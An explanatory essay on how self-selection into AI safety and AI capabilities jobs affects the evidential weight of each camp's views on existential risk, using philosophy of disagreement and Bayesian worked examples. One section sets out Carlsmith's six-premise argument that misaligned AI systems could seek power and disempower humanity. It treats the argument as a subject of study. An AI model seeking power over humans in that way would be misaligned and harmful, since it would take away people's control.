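# Self-selection into AI safety and AI capabilities work, and what it does to each camp's testimony

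## The two camps and how people sort themselves into them

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Those who find the arguments for such a risk convincing tend to take work that reduces it, while those who find the arguments weak are freer to take work that makes AI systems more powerful. This is self-selection, in which people choose to join or avoid a group, here partly because of what they already believe.

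Self-selection makes it harder for people outside the field to rely on experts. Suppose an outsider visits an AI safety organisation and finds that nearly everyone there thinks the danger from AI is serious, then visits a team that builds AI models and finds that nearly everyone there thinks it is remote or exaggerated. Both groups know far more about AI than she does. But if each attracted mostly people who already held its view, the agreement within each group may be better evidence of who applies for which job than of how dangerous AI is.

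### The terms

The safety camp consists of people whose work is mainly to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, and the capabilities camp consists of people whose work is mainly to make AI systems more capable. Both definitions are based on people's jobs. If they were based on beliefs, the members of each camp would agree by definition, and their agreement would need no explanation.

Testimony is someone's stated belief, used by others as evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that it happens whenever one person tells another something, not only in court. What people state can differ from what they believe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. The news site Axios quoted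 his post in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). This is one former employee's account of other people's conversations, but if it is accurate, public statements from inside the companies understate the worry there.

To discount testimony is to give it less weight, or to correct it for the direction in which it is likely to be skewed. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilos heavy, anyone who knows this can subtract the two kilos, but a scale that reads at random is useless. The same distinction applies to a consensus, which is wide agreement within a group. The way the group formed may make its agreement uninformative, or may only bias it in one direction.

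An epistemic peer is someone about as likely as you to judge a given question correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists factors that affect this likelihood, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent on the question and bias. Peers need not match on every factor, since a strength in one can offset a weakness in another. A safety researcher may have spent years on the arguments about risk, while an engineer may know much more about how a large model behaves in training, and it is hard to say whether these advantages cancel out.

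The outsider is probably not a peer of either camp. She needs an expert's guidance but doesn't know enough to choose the expert, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman called the novice/expert problem. The encyclopedia lists five kinds of evidence Goldman proposed she could use: the arguments the rival experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. Self-selection most directly weakens the evidence from other experts' agreement, because they may have come to the field by the same route. No one can have a track record on human extinction, though people do have records on nearer forecasts.

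According to the Equal Weight View, a prominent position in the philosophy of disagreement, you may not dismiss a peer's opinion merely because it conflicts with yours; you need a reason independent of the disagreement. Self-selection appeals to people who want to discount testimony because it offers such a reason. An outsider can look into how people came to their jobs without first deciding who is right about AI.

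The philosopher Nick Bostrom, on the site *Existential Risk*, defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth before its time, or could ruin most of its future prospects for good. A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports figures from about 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to effectively zero for Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner.

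People often have different outcomes in mind when they give such odds. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, while Dario Amodei, its chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Amodei's higher number does not show that he is more pessimistic, because his estimate did not specify extinction or a deadline. Comparing such estimates can therefore make two camps look further apart or closer together than they are.

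### Three filters

The most obvious filter is people's choice of which field to enter, which can produce strong agreement within each camp without anyone changing their mind or lying. In an invented example, 10,000 people have the skills to work on AI, of whom 1,000 find the case for existential risk convincing and 9,000 do not. A fifth of the believers and one in 500 of the doubters go into safety work. Safety organisations then contain 200 believers and 18 doubters, so 92% of their staff are believers, compared with 10% of the original pool. If a tenth of the believers and three-tenths of the doubters build models instead, those teams contain 100 believers and 2,700 doubters, making them 96% doubters.

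In this example, the safety organisations would mislead a visitor far more than the model-building teams, whose 96% is close to the pool's 90%. This result depends on the starting figures. If nine in ten of the pool had been believers, the safety organisations would have been the somewhat better guide. The visitor sees both groups but not the pool, so it is hard for her to tell which is the better guide.

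People can also drop out while hearing the arguments, before they ever apply for a job. *But have they engaged with the arguments*, an essay by Philip Trammell that circulated on the forum LessWrong, describes people who hear a series of arguments and stop when one fails to convince them. Those who hear the whole case are then mostly people who found each step plausible. One commenter, Charlie Steiner, thought the result would be much the same if people sampled all the arguments at different rates and lost patience with the case as a whole. Either way, everyone who has studied the case can agree with it even though most people who started listening gave up.

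People also sort themselves later, by leaving. A safety researcher who decides that the risk is small has a reason to find other work, and a model builder who becomes frightened has a reason to resign. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and he said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His departure took one worried person out of the capabilities camp without adding one to the safety camp. When a group's moderates leave, its average view becomes more extreme, an effect called evaporative cooling.

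Self-selection also affects which arguments get developed. People who find the case for existential risk compelling may spend a career on it, answering objections, while people who think it silly will rarely spend years writing a careful refutation. After a decade or two, the case for concern is long, detailed and well defended, and much of the case against it consists of first reactions. A fair-minded reader of everything in print may then find the case for concern stronger because more people worked on it. The opposite imbalance can arise inside an AI company, where skilled people put a great deal of effort into showing that the next model is feasible and useful, and less into asking whether anyone should build it.

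The outsider can avoid the filters on people by ignoring headcounts and reading the arguments, but this last filter will still affect what she reads, because it depends on who cared enough to write.

### Influence, interest and copying

Agreement within a camp has other possible causes, and people often run them together with self-selection.

Some people adopt a camp's views only after joining it. A new employee with no firm opinion, for example, may come to share colleagues' view after a year of eating lunch with them. In self-selection, by contrast, the belief comes before the job. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) offers a small illustration from Harvard, where an audience gave a median risk of about 50% before the event, against 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The speakers could not have caused that gap. The paper lists self-selection as a likely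 reason, along with changes in the question and the two years between the surveys. Other people may also have influenced the audience long before the event.

Financial interest is a separate influence from self-selection. An engineer who holds shares in an AI company loses money if the public becomes afraid of AI, and a safety researcher's salary may depend on donors who think the danger is real. Either of them might have held the same opinion with no money at stake. Coxon's case separates the two explanations better than most. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and he still held equity in his previous employer, OpenAI, as he told Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He would lose money if his warning lowered the value of AI companies, so a wish to protect his shares is a poor explanation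 of what he said. Selection is still a possible explanation, because reporters interview the researcher who resigns, while colleagues who saw the same systems and felt no urge to leave seldom say so publicly.

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts and asked what mistakes their movement had made. Too little independent thought was a common theme. Two opinions are independent if, once you know the truth of the matter, knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. Copying destroys this independence. If forty people took their view from one respected colleague, an outsider has only that colleague's judgement, repeated forty times. Self-selection is a different problem because the forty may each have thought the question through alone, but people who did the same and reached the opposite answer are not in the group.

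An outsider who suspects that a camp's members copied their views from each other should look for the people who reasoned first. If she suspects that joining changed their views, she should ask what they believed beforehand. If she suspects financial interest, she should listen for people who speak against their own financial interest. If the problem is self-selection, these checks are not enough, and she also has to find the people who never joined.

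### Where the two-camp picture fails

The industry does not divide neatly into two camps. Some of the companies that build the most capable models were founded by people who feared them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company was founded because its founders believed AI may have an enormous impact and were not confident that it would go well. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", as recorded in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The selection process that led these founders into capabilities work did not exclude people who were worried about AI.

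Concern extends beyond the founders to employees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that some want training of new models to stop. The article cannot establish how common this view is, because people who talk to reporters have also selected themselves, but it is strong evidence that the capabilities camp is not uniformly calm.

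According to The Next Web, Coxon said that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. If he is right, taking a job on a model-building team is weak evidence of what someone believes about the danger, since the choice may reflect their view of competitors.

Many people do both kinds of work, sometimes in the same project. Anthropic divides its research into three areas: capabilities, which makes systems better at tasks in general; alignment capabilities, which develops training methods to make them more helpful, honest and harmless; and alignment science, which checks whether those methods work. A researcher in alignment capabilities could belong to either camp. The best-known example of this work is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made models better behaved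 and much easier to sell. Safety researchers still argue over whether it counts as safety research, though Anthropic thinks it does. The company also concedes that its work on AI development may bias it towards expecting rapid progress. Both camps might share that expectation for the same reason.

McLean found the safety camp more split on important questions than an outsider might infer. Seven of the 17 experts accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. As McLean points out, all 17 were at least somewhat persuaded that AI poses an existential risk. Selection may therefore explain their agreement on that broad claim, but little beyond it.

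The largest group belongs to neither camp. Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views within days, but hardly any of the people who saw it will change careers over it. Within the profession, 77% of respondents to Field's survey agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while only 9% worked in safety. The agreement was mild, since 43% also thought that such risks are overstated. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of the AI researchers in a much larger survey raised existential risk when asked what worried them most. This suggests that much of the apparent opposition to the safety camp comes from researchers who are preoccupied with other things.

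People disagree about how an outsider should treat the two camps' testimony. Some would have her discount the safety camp in particular, because it consists of the minority who happened to be persuaded by a set of hard-to-test arguments. One forum comment expresses this suspicion in its title, *In group "consensus" could just be selection effects*. Others reply that the capabilities camp deserves at least as large a discount, since its members also chose their work partly because of their beliefs and many have a financial stake in it. A third view is that she should discount both camps only a little and focus on judging the arguments, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who is drawn to it.

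## What agreement within a self-selected group can show

How far to discount either camp's testimony depends on how much evidence its agreement provides. Philosophers of disagreement mostly start from the principle that another opinion counts only to the extent that it is independent of those already counted. This principle is easy to apply to people who copy each other, but harder to apply to people who reached the same answer independently and then went to work together.

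### Independence and numbers

Adam Elga, in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010), imagines a group of advisers whom you respect and who always end up agreeing with one another. If you learn that one of them thinks you are wrong about something, that should worry you. Learning that a second member thinks so too should not worry you any further, because you already knew that the second would agree with the first. Disagreement from an adviser who had worked alone would give you further reason to worry, since you could not have known what she would conclude. Elga regards the principle as completely uncontroversial.

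Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), rejects the Equal Weight View that Elga has defended, but he agrees that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence." A handful of people who reach a belief separately may be better evidence for it than millions who got it from each other or from a common source. Kelly takes an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost all the philosophers of his generation who had trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic ones. Most of those who had trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen could not believe that this was an accident. In Kelly's view, Cohen should sharply discount the numbers on both sides, since many of these philosophers believe what their teachers believed. That may not make them less reliable, and might make them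 more reliable if their teachers were good, but their opinions add little evidence to their teachers' opinions.

An AI researcher's employer may be as good a clue to her opinions as a university was to the opinions of Cohen's colleagues. But the cause may be different, because the Oxford students picked up their view after they arrived, and many safety researchers already had theirs when they started.

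Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), makes the same point about a guru's slavish followers and about rumours, where hearing a story from a fourth person adds nothing if all four passed it on uncritically. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that going by how many people agree is often a bad idea, but argues that the general principle behind these cases is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption.

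Opinions can depend on each other in several ways. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes a patient who gets the same diagnosis from two doctors. The doctors may have had similar training, used the same test results or talked to each other. Any of these could explain their agreement, but each calls for a different adjustment to the weight it gets, and people are bad at making some of these adjustments. In experiments the paper reviews, laypeople failed to see how much sources repeat each other when they share evidence, though they seemed to judge the effect of a shared background more accurately.

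Self-selection can make a group's agreement uninformative even when its members reached their views independently. For example, a clinic might employ only doctors who had already diagnosed a patient with a disease. Their agreement would tell the patient nothing, even if they had trained in different countries, run their own tests and never discussed the case.

### Whether the agreement was predictable

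Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) replies to an objection by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey by proposing a test for dependence that does not rely on anyone having copied anyone else. The test helps show why the clinic's agreement is worthless.

Barnett starts with a logic exam. You are stuck on a question, so you look at your neighbours' papers. Anna has put one answer, and Beth and Chad have both put the opposite. All three are about equally good at logic, so you should go with Beth and Chad. But if you saw Chad copy from Beth, you have no more reason to trust their answer than Anna's.

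Lackey argued in 2013 that nobody had defined the kind of dependence that makes Chad's answer worthless. If Chad checked Beth's reasoning before he copied it, his agreement is worth something. It is also worth something if he copied her because he had looked into how reliable she is, since you then have a second opinion of Beth but not of Anna. His answer adds nothing only if he would have copied Beth whatever she wrote and however bad she was at logic. But Lackey said that in that case he is reasoning so badly that he is not the others' epistemic peer, and you can dismiss him for that reason. She concluded that dependent opinions among real peers do tend to count. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate a related point of hers with two experts who both rely on a newly published book. Each brings her own expertise to reading it, so a novice has more reason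 to believe the book's claim after hearing from both than after hearing from one.

Barnett replies that this works only if peers are defined as people who reason equally well. If peers are defined as people who are equally likely to be right, then Chad is Beth's peer even when he blindly copies her answer, because he is right whenever she is. His answer still adds no evidence once you have seen hers, and only its dependence on hers can explain why.

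He also gives a case in which nobody copies or reasons badly. Chicken-sexers judge whether a chicken is male or female from how it looks or moves. Dawn goes by the chicken's head movements, while millions of other people go by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either of them. Dawn judges a passing chicken female, and the millions judge it male. An onlooker who can't use either method should think the two answers equally likely, because one method has failed on this chicken and she can't tell which. Without Dawn's judgment, the onlooker should be 90% confident that the chicken is male, whether she has heard from one person who watches the strut or from millions.

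The strut-watchers may never have met, and each may have discovered the method alone. Their opinions are still redundant by Barnett's test, because anyone who knew how the watchers worked could have predicted that they would agree. Under that test, one opinion is completely dependent on another if you could be certain of it in advance, given the other. "In advance" means setting aside what the people actually concluded, since any opinion would count as predictable once you had heard it.

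The test also applies to Lackey's cases. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, so her answer alone justifies 83% confidence. If Chad copies her blindly, his agreement leaves that confidence unchanged. If he catches half of her mistakes and never spoils a correct answer, his agreement raises it to about 91%, because he might have disagreed. If he works alone and is also right five times in six, his agreement raises it to 96%. The chance that both are right is then 25/36 and the chance that both are wrong is 1/36, so the odds that their shared answer is correct are 25 to 1.

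Good thinkers are somewhat predictable because they tend to be right. Two students with that record will agree at least two-thirds of the time even if they never look at each other's papers. This is why Barnett, too, defines independence with the truth held fixed.

Agreement between two people can be stronger or weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently. If they look for chances to disagree, or have such different strengths that they rarely make the same mistake, you should be especially confident when they agree. On this reasoning, a claim about AI that both a worried safety researcher and a sceptical model builder accept deserves extra weight, unless some other influence pushes them both the same way.

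The test also applies to an organisation that people join only if they think the risk from AI is serious. An outsider who knows this can predict what every member thinks about the risk before meeting them. As with the strut-watchers, the second member's opinion therefore adds no evidence to the first's. The first member's opinion adds none either, because whoever the outsider met first was certain to call the risk serious whether or not it is. When Chad copied Beth, their agreement still carried the weight of one opinion, because Beth had worked on the problem and could have reached a different answer.

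The members may nonetheless have reasoned carefully and separately; the problem is how the outsider found them. In Barnett's account, what the person weighing an opinion knows determines whether it is dependent, so the same researcher's opinion can be more informative to one person than to another. Someone who picked her out as a student, before she had heard any argument about AI, would learn something from her conclusion, while someone who meets her at a safety organisation would not.

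### Ten people hear one argument

One of Barnett's last cases resembles the situation in AI. Beth thinks of an argument and Chad finds it convincing. To judge how much evidence his agreement provides, you have to estimate how likely he was to be persuaded if the argument was good, and how likely if it was bad. If Beth is so charismatic that she would have persuaded him either way, his agreement is very little evidence that the argument is good.

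Thomas Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, recommends much the same pair of estimates for any disagreement: how probable it is that this person would say this if the claim is true, and how probable if it is false. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and applying it here means multiplying your odds on the claim by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

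Suppose ten people hear an argument that AI poses a serious risk, and each thinks it over alone. The argument persuades 60% of listeners if the risk is serious and 40% if it is not. It persuades six of the ten, who join safety organisations, and the other four go to work building AI.

If a listener is chosen at random from people who heard the argument, their view provides a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, in favour of serious risk if they were persuaded and 1.5 against if they weren't. An outsider who starts at 50% could reach very different estimates depending on which of the ten she hears from and how she treats their testimony.

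| What the outsider does | Likelihood ratio | Her probability of serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that everyone in one camp agrees | 1 | 50% |
| Treats the six in safety as a random sample | 1.5⁶, about 11.4 in favour | 92% |
| Treats the four who build AI as a random sample | 1.5⁴, about 5.1 against | 16% |
| Counts all ten | 1.5², or 2.25 in favour | 69% |

People who are persuaded that the risk is serious go into safety work, and those who aren't go into capabilities work, so each camp would be unanimous whether or not the risk is serious. Unanimity therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. The agreement of all six safety researchers, or of all four engineers, gives an outsider no evidence about the risk.

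A headcount is different because the sorting does not determine how many of the ten the argument persuades. The argument would persuade exactly six about 25% of the time if the risk is serious, and about 11% of the time if it is not. Dividing 25 by 11 gives roughly the 2.25 in the table. Equivalently, four of the persuaded cancel out the four unpersuaded, and the remaining two contribute a factor of 1.5 each, which multiply to 2.25.

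So sorting people into two rival offices loses no information if the outsider counts all ten opinions. She goes wrong when she visits only one office and treats the people there as typical of everyone who heard the argument. She can then reach 92% or 16%, depending on which office she visits, even if neither the safety researchers nor the engineers say anything untrue.

An outsider who visits both camps can also be misled because she doesn't hear from people who end up in neither. Suppose two of the four doubters become dentists instead of engineers. She finds six people who think the risk is serious and two who don't, which gives a ratio of about 5.1 in favour, more than double the correct figure for all ten. If instead two of the six worried people leave the industry altogether, as Jacob Coxon did, she finds four on each side, and the evidence seems to cancel out.

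How the outsider should count the group depends on whether people's opinions affect their chances of dropping out. If persuaded and unpersuaded listeners were equally likely to become dentists, the eight who remained would be a smaller but fair sample, and she could count their opinions without adjustment. If only doubters become dentists, she should count each missing person as a doubter, which brings her back to 2.25. She can do this without meeting the dentists, but she has to know that they exist and what sort of people they were. When people hear a series of arguments and some drop out at each stage, she has more missing people to account for.

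The sorting in this example is perfect, and real sorting is looser. Suppose that people join safety work at the rates used earlier, a fifth of those who find the argument convincing and one in 500 of those who don't. If the risk is serious and 60% of the pool is convinced, about 99.3% of safety staff will be believers. If it is not serious and only 40% of the pool is convinced, about 98.5% will be. Meeting six believers in a row therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, which is close enough to 1 that the outsider can ignore it. If she treated them as a random sample, she would get 11.4.

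Doubters make up about 0.7% of the staff there if the risk is serious and 1.5% if it is not, so meeting one by chance gives her a ratio of about 2.2 against serious risk. That is stronger evidence than an unpersuaded listener from the original pool would provide. Likewise, a frightened engineer on a team that attracts people who are not afraid is stronger evidence for serious risk than a frightened person from the original pool. Both comparisons assume that she met the person by chance, which is not true of an outsider who learned of the frightened engineer from a newspaper.

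The figure of 2.25 rests on two questionable assumptions. The first is that an argument for serious risk persuades more people when the risk is serious. If the argument appeals to people for some other reason, such as being dramatic or well told, it might persuade 60% of listeners whether or not the risk is serious, and then even a complete count of all ten is no evidence about the risk. Nobody knows the real figures for any argument about AI. The second assumption is that the ten people think it over alone. Researchers talk to each other constantly, and Pilditch and colleagues argue that the standard Bayesian tools cannot at present represent even a small network of people who exchange views. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, works through three cases in which someone defers to two experts, and the right way to combine their opinions depends on what she already believes about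 how the two are related. An outsider can therefore work out the direction of the adjustment more easily than its size.

### Correcting a skewed average

The ten listeners answered yes or no, but most people's views about AI risk are matters of degree, and an outsider may hear how worried a group is on average. If people join the group because they are worried, that average will overstate the worry among everyone who considered the question. With enough information, the outsider can calculate by how much.

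Suppose that views in the whole pool follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its spread is measured in standard deviations, and about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose also that everyone whose level of worry is above a certain cutoff joins, and nobody else does. Let *a* be the number of standard deviations by which the cutoff lies above the pool's average. Then the joiners' average lies above the pool's average by

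φ(*a*) / (1 − Φ(*a*)) standard deviations.

Here φ(*a*), a small phi, is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff, which is e^(−*a*²/2) divided by the square root of 2π. Φ(*a*), a capital phi, is the share of the pool below the cutoff, so 1 − Φ(*a*) is the share that joins. The formula is an average, the sum of the joiners' positions divided by the number of joiners. On the standard bell curve the sum equals φ(*a*), because the slope of the curve at any point *x* is −*x*φ(*x*).

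For example, suppose people score their worry about AI from 0 to 100, the pool averages 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and everyone above 50 joins a safety organisation. The cutoff is one standard deviation above the average, so *a* is 1. Dividing the height of the curve there (0.242) by the share who join (0.159) gives about 1.53, so the joiners average about 1.53 standard deviations above the pool, or about 55. An outsider who knows the standard deviation and how far the cutoff is above the pool's average can subtract 15 from the joiners' average to recover the pool's average of 40. If the cutoff were at the pool's average, the joiners would average 0.8 standard deviations above it, and if the cutoff were two standard deviations up, they would average 2.37 above. For a group that people join because they are unworried, the outsider adds the correction instead.

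To do this for a real organisation, she would first have to decide who belongs in the pool. It might be everyone with the skills for the job, or only those who have heard the arguments, and the two groups could have quite different averages. She would then need the share of that pool that joined, which gives her *a*, so the size of a camp matters as well as its opinions.

She would also need to know the spread of opinion in the pool, and the spread inside the organisation is a poor substitute. In the example, the joiners' scores have a standard deviation of about 4.5, compared with 10 for the pool, because the cutoff removed everyone at the lower end. If she used 4.5, she would subtract about 7 points and conclude that the pool averages 48.

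People also choose jobs for the salary, the city or the colleagues, and organisations turn some applicants away. These other influences make the skew smaller than it would be if worry alone decided who joined. If people join according to a mixture of motives that correlates at 0.5 with their level of worry, and the mixture also follows a bell curve, the joiners' average worry is only half as far above the pool's as the formula gives. An outsider who assumed that worry alone decided who joined would therefore correct too much.

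What sets the cutoff also matters. Suppose safety organisations have a limited number of posts and fill them with the most worried 16% of the pool. If the whole pool becomes five points more worried, the staff's average also rises by five points, and the outsider can observe the change directly. If instead anyone above 50 can join, the same change raises the staff's average only from about 55.3 to 56.4, because it also brings in many people who are just over the line. The share of the pool that joins nearly doubles, from 16% to 31%, so she would learn more from the group's size than from how worried its members are.

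Stated probabilities need one more adjustment because, as Mulligan notes, they cannot strictly follow a bell curve, which extends forever in both directions, while probabilities stop at 0 and 1. One solution is to convert each person's probability into odds and apply the formula to the logarithm of the odds. Even a perfect correction recovers only what the whole pool thinks, and the pool may be wrong or may have taken its opinion from a few influential people.

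An outsider will rarely have all these figures, and it may be tempting to give up and ignore anyone whose job predicts their opinion. That would be a mistake, because even a scale that always reads heavy still shows whether you have gained weight. Mulligan describes a rougher correction that needs only a guess at what the person was likely to say. He adapts it from work by the statisticians Christian Genest and Mark Schervish:

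new probability = old probability + λ × (what the person says − what you expected them to say)

λ (lambda) is the weight you give the person, based on how much insight they have that you have not already taken into account. A λ of 0 means that you learn nothing from them. In Mulligan's example, he asks a conservative colleague whether a tax rise on the rich is just. Mulligan should hardly change his mind if the colleague says no, as expected, but a surprising yes should make him more confident that the tax rise is just.

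Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. She expects a safety researcher to say 60% and an engineer at an AI company to say 5%, and she gives each of them a weight of 0.3. If the researcher does say 60%, the outsider should stay at 20%. If the researcher says 30%, she should go down to 11%, even though 30% is higher than her own figure, because the researcher is less worried than she expected. If the engineer says 30%, she should go up to about 28%. If she ignored both of them because of where they work, she would miss useful evidence.

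The method depends heavily on her guesses. If she assumes safety researchers are more extreme than they are, she will treat ordinary expressions of concern as reassuring. But the mathematics rules out some of the more convenient guesses. She cannot consistently think a catastrophe is unlikely while thinking that the researcher has great insight and will probably call it very likely, because expecting that should already have raised her own estimate. With a starting estimate of 20% and a weight of 0.3, the most she can expect the researcher to say is about 67%. If she expects to hear 90%, she has to give the researcher less weight or start with a higher estimate.

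## The case for discounting the safety camp's consensus

Some people think an outsider should discount the safety camp's testimony more heavily than anyone else's. Members of the camp often point out that most people who know the arguments for AI risk well also accept them. On this view, an outsider should expect this agreement whether or not the arguments are good, because people who find them weak stop listening.

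### Who hears the later arguments

Philip Trammell's essay, which *But have they engaged with the arguments* quotes at length, describes the process as a series of rounds. Someone comes across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money, and hears a first set of arguments for it. The arguments seem to her as strong as they really are, plus or minus a random error that averages zero across all listeners. If she doesn't find them compelling enough, she stops there. Otherwise, she raises her remaining objections, the claim's advocates reply with a second set of arguments, and so on.

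Suppose 1,000 people hear the first round of arguments and 30% accept it. Those 300 hear a second round, and 60% accept it. The remaining 180 hear the last round, and 90% accept it, which leaves 162 believers. They are 90% of the people who heard the whole case and 16% of the people who began. A believer can truthfully say that nearly everyone who has studied all the arguments agrees with her, and that most of the doubters she meets have never heard the later ones.

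The change in audience could produce most of the rise from 30% to 90%, even if all three arguments are equally good. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 listeners are receptive to this kind of reasoning and accept any given argument 90% of the time, while the other 800 do so 15% of the time. The first argument persuades 180 receptive people and 120 others, or 300 in total. Of those 300, the second persuades 162 receptive people and 18 others, or 180 in total. Receptive people have now gone from 20% of the audience to 90%, and the third argument persuades about 149 of the remaining 180, or 83%.

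This works only if receptiveness lasts from one round to the next. If each listener's errors were independent across arguments, people who accepted the first argument by luck would be no more likely than anyone else to accept the second, and a 90% acceptance rate in the last round would fairly measure how persuasive the last argument is. Lasting differences seem more realistic, since some people enjoy long abstract arguments and others distrust them on principle, but nobody has measured how large these differences are for AI risk.

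The model also doesn't show whether the receptive people are right. The forum user who reposted Trammell's essay adds that ability in some fields is very unequal, so a few people may contribute far more than everyone else. A small group with a strange conclusion might therefore be the few who can follow a difficult argument, or it might be those who remained after the sensible people left, and the two would look much the same to an outsider.

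Trammell goes further, saying that most people chosen at random would remain unpersuaded even if they had to hear every argument. The numbers alone can't establish this. In the example, believers would become a majority of the original 1,000 if about 40% of the 838 people who left or rejected the last round changed their minds on hearing the rest. That could happen if the later rounds answer the objections that made people leave, but it is much less likely if they left because they disliked the subject in general.

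The closest thing to a trial is a small poll reported in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Members of the American public estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated again. About 65% gave the same answer as before, 20% went up and 15% went down, and the average rose by about 1.3%. This gives Trammell some support, though each respondent read only one short argument, not the whole case. The answers were also noisy. Respondents rated a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, among the most compelling. And the respondents as a group were not doubters to begin with, since their average estimate before reading was 24% and the median was 11%.

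### Why each objection looks mistaken

Trammell also describes what happens when the case for a claim is a long chain of steps that each seem plausible. Suppose there are five steps, and 80% of people accept each one, independently of the others. Only about 33% of people accept all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The other 67% reject the conclusion, but they disagree about which step is wrong, and 80% of people accept whichever step a given sceptic rejects.

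Even most of the other sceptics accept the step she rejects. People who accept that step but reject another make up 47% of the population (80% minus 33%), which is 70% of all sceptics. A believer can therefore belong to a minority of one in three and still find that most people, including most of her opponents, agree with her on each specific point.

The best-known arguments about AI do have this form. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six premises about the period up to 2070:

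- It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
- There will be strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned systems, whose goals are acceptable to people, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
- Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
- The problem will grow until humanity has lost power entirely.
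- That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Published critics object to different steps of this argument. As Thorstad notes, some doubt that anyone could build such powerful systems by 2070. Adam Bales distinguishes several kinds of disempowerment and questions whether the worst of them will happen. Other philosophers hold views on which a future without humans need not be a catastrophe. Thorstad disputes the premises about misalignment and power-seeking. If 80% of people accepted each of the six premises independently, only about 26% would accept all six, but 80% would still disagree with any critic who rejected a single premise.

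The fact that most people are sceptical of the conclusion is not evidence that it is false. Suppose all five steps in the earlier example are true, and people judge each step correctly 80% of the time. Only a third of them will reach the true conclusion, and everyone in the sceptical majority will have made at least one mistake. A majority vote on the conclusion would give the wrong answer, even though separate votes on the five steps would get all of them right. Trammell's example is worrying only if people accept the steps for some reason other than good judgement, such as wording so vague that each step is easy to accept without much thought.

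The case for catastrophe may also not be a single chain. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites Barrett and Baum, and also Sotala, who argue that readers often mistake a case with many separate paths to catastrophe for one with a single path, where every step has to go wrong in order. With three separate five-step paths, each as plausible as before, 70% of people would accept at least one. Real paths share some steps, since all of them require that someone builds very capable AI. If the three paths share their first two steps, the figure falls to 57%, still well above the 33% for a single path.

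### Sempere's uneasiness

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere used Trammell's essay in a wider case against very high estimates of AI risk, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He thought AI risk was probably more like a chain of events that must all happen than a set of separate paths to disaster, though he was unsure how much more. His main complaint was that a small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time producing convincing arguments for danger, while no community had put the same effort into looking for arguments against it.

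Suppose each side has ten good arguments, and full-time advocates have found nine of theirs while occasional critics have found three. A reader then sees nine arguments from the advocates and three from the critics, although the two sides are evenly matched.

Sempere had also heard advocates say that newcomers each have their own peculiar reason for rejecting AI doom, so advocates can persuade them individually but not as a group. The five-step example predicts this pattern, which would appear whether the argument is sound and people misjudge it in various ways or it is unsound and has several weak steps.

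Some members of Samotsvety, Sempere's forecasting group, compared the safety camp with Christian apologists, who defend their faith by argument. One of them suspected that most apologists, like most libertarians and Marxists, sincerely feel that they win the debate, because they have answers to all the common objections and their opponents don't even know those answers exist. But far more people work full time as apologists than as anti-apologists. Similarly, philosophers of religion are far more likely than other philosophers to believe in God.

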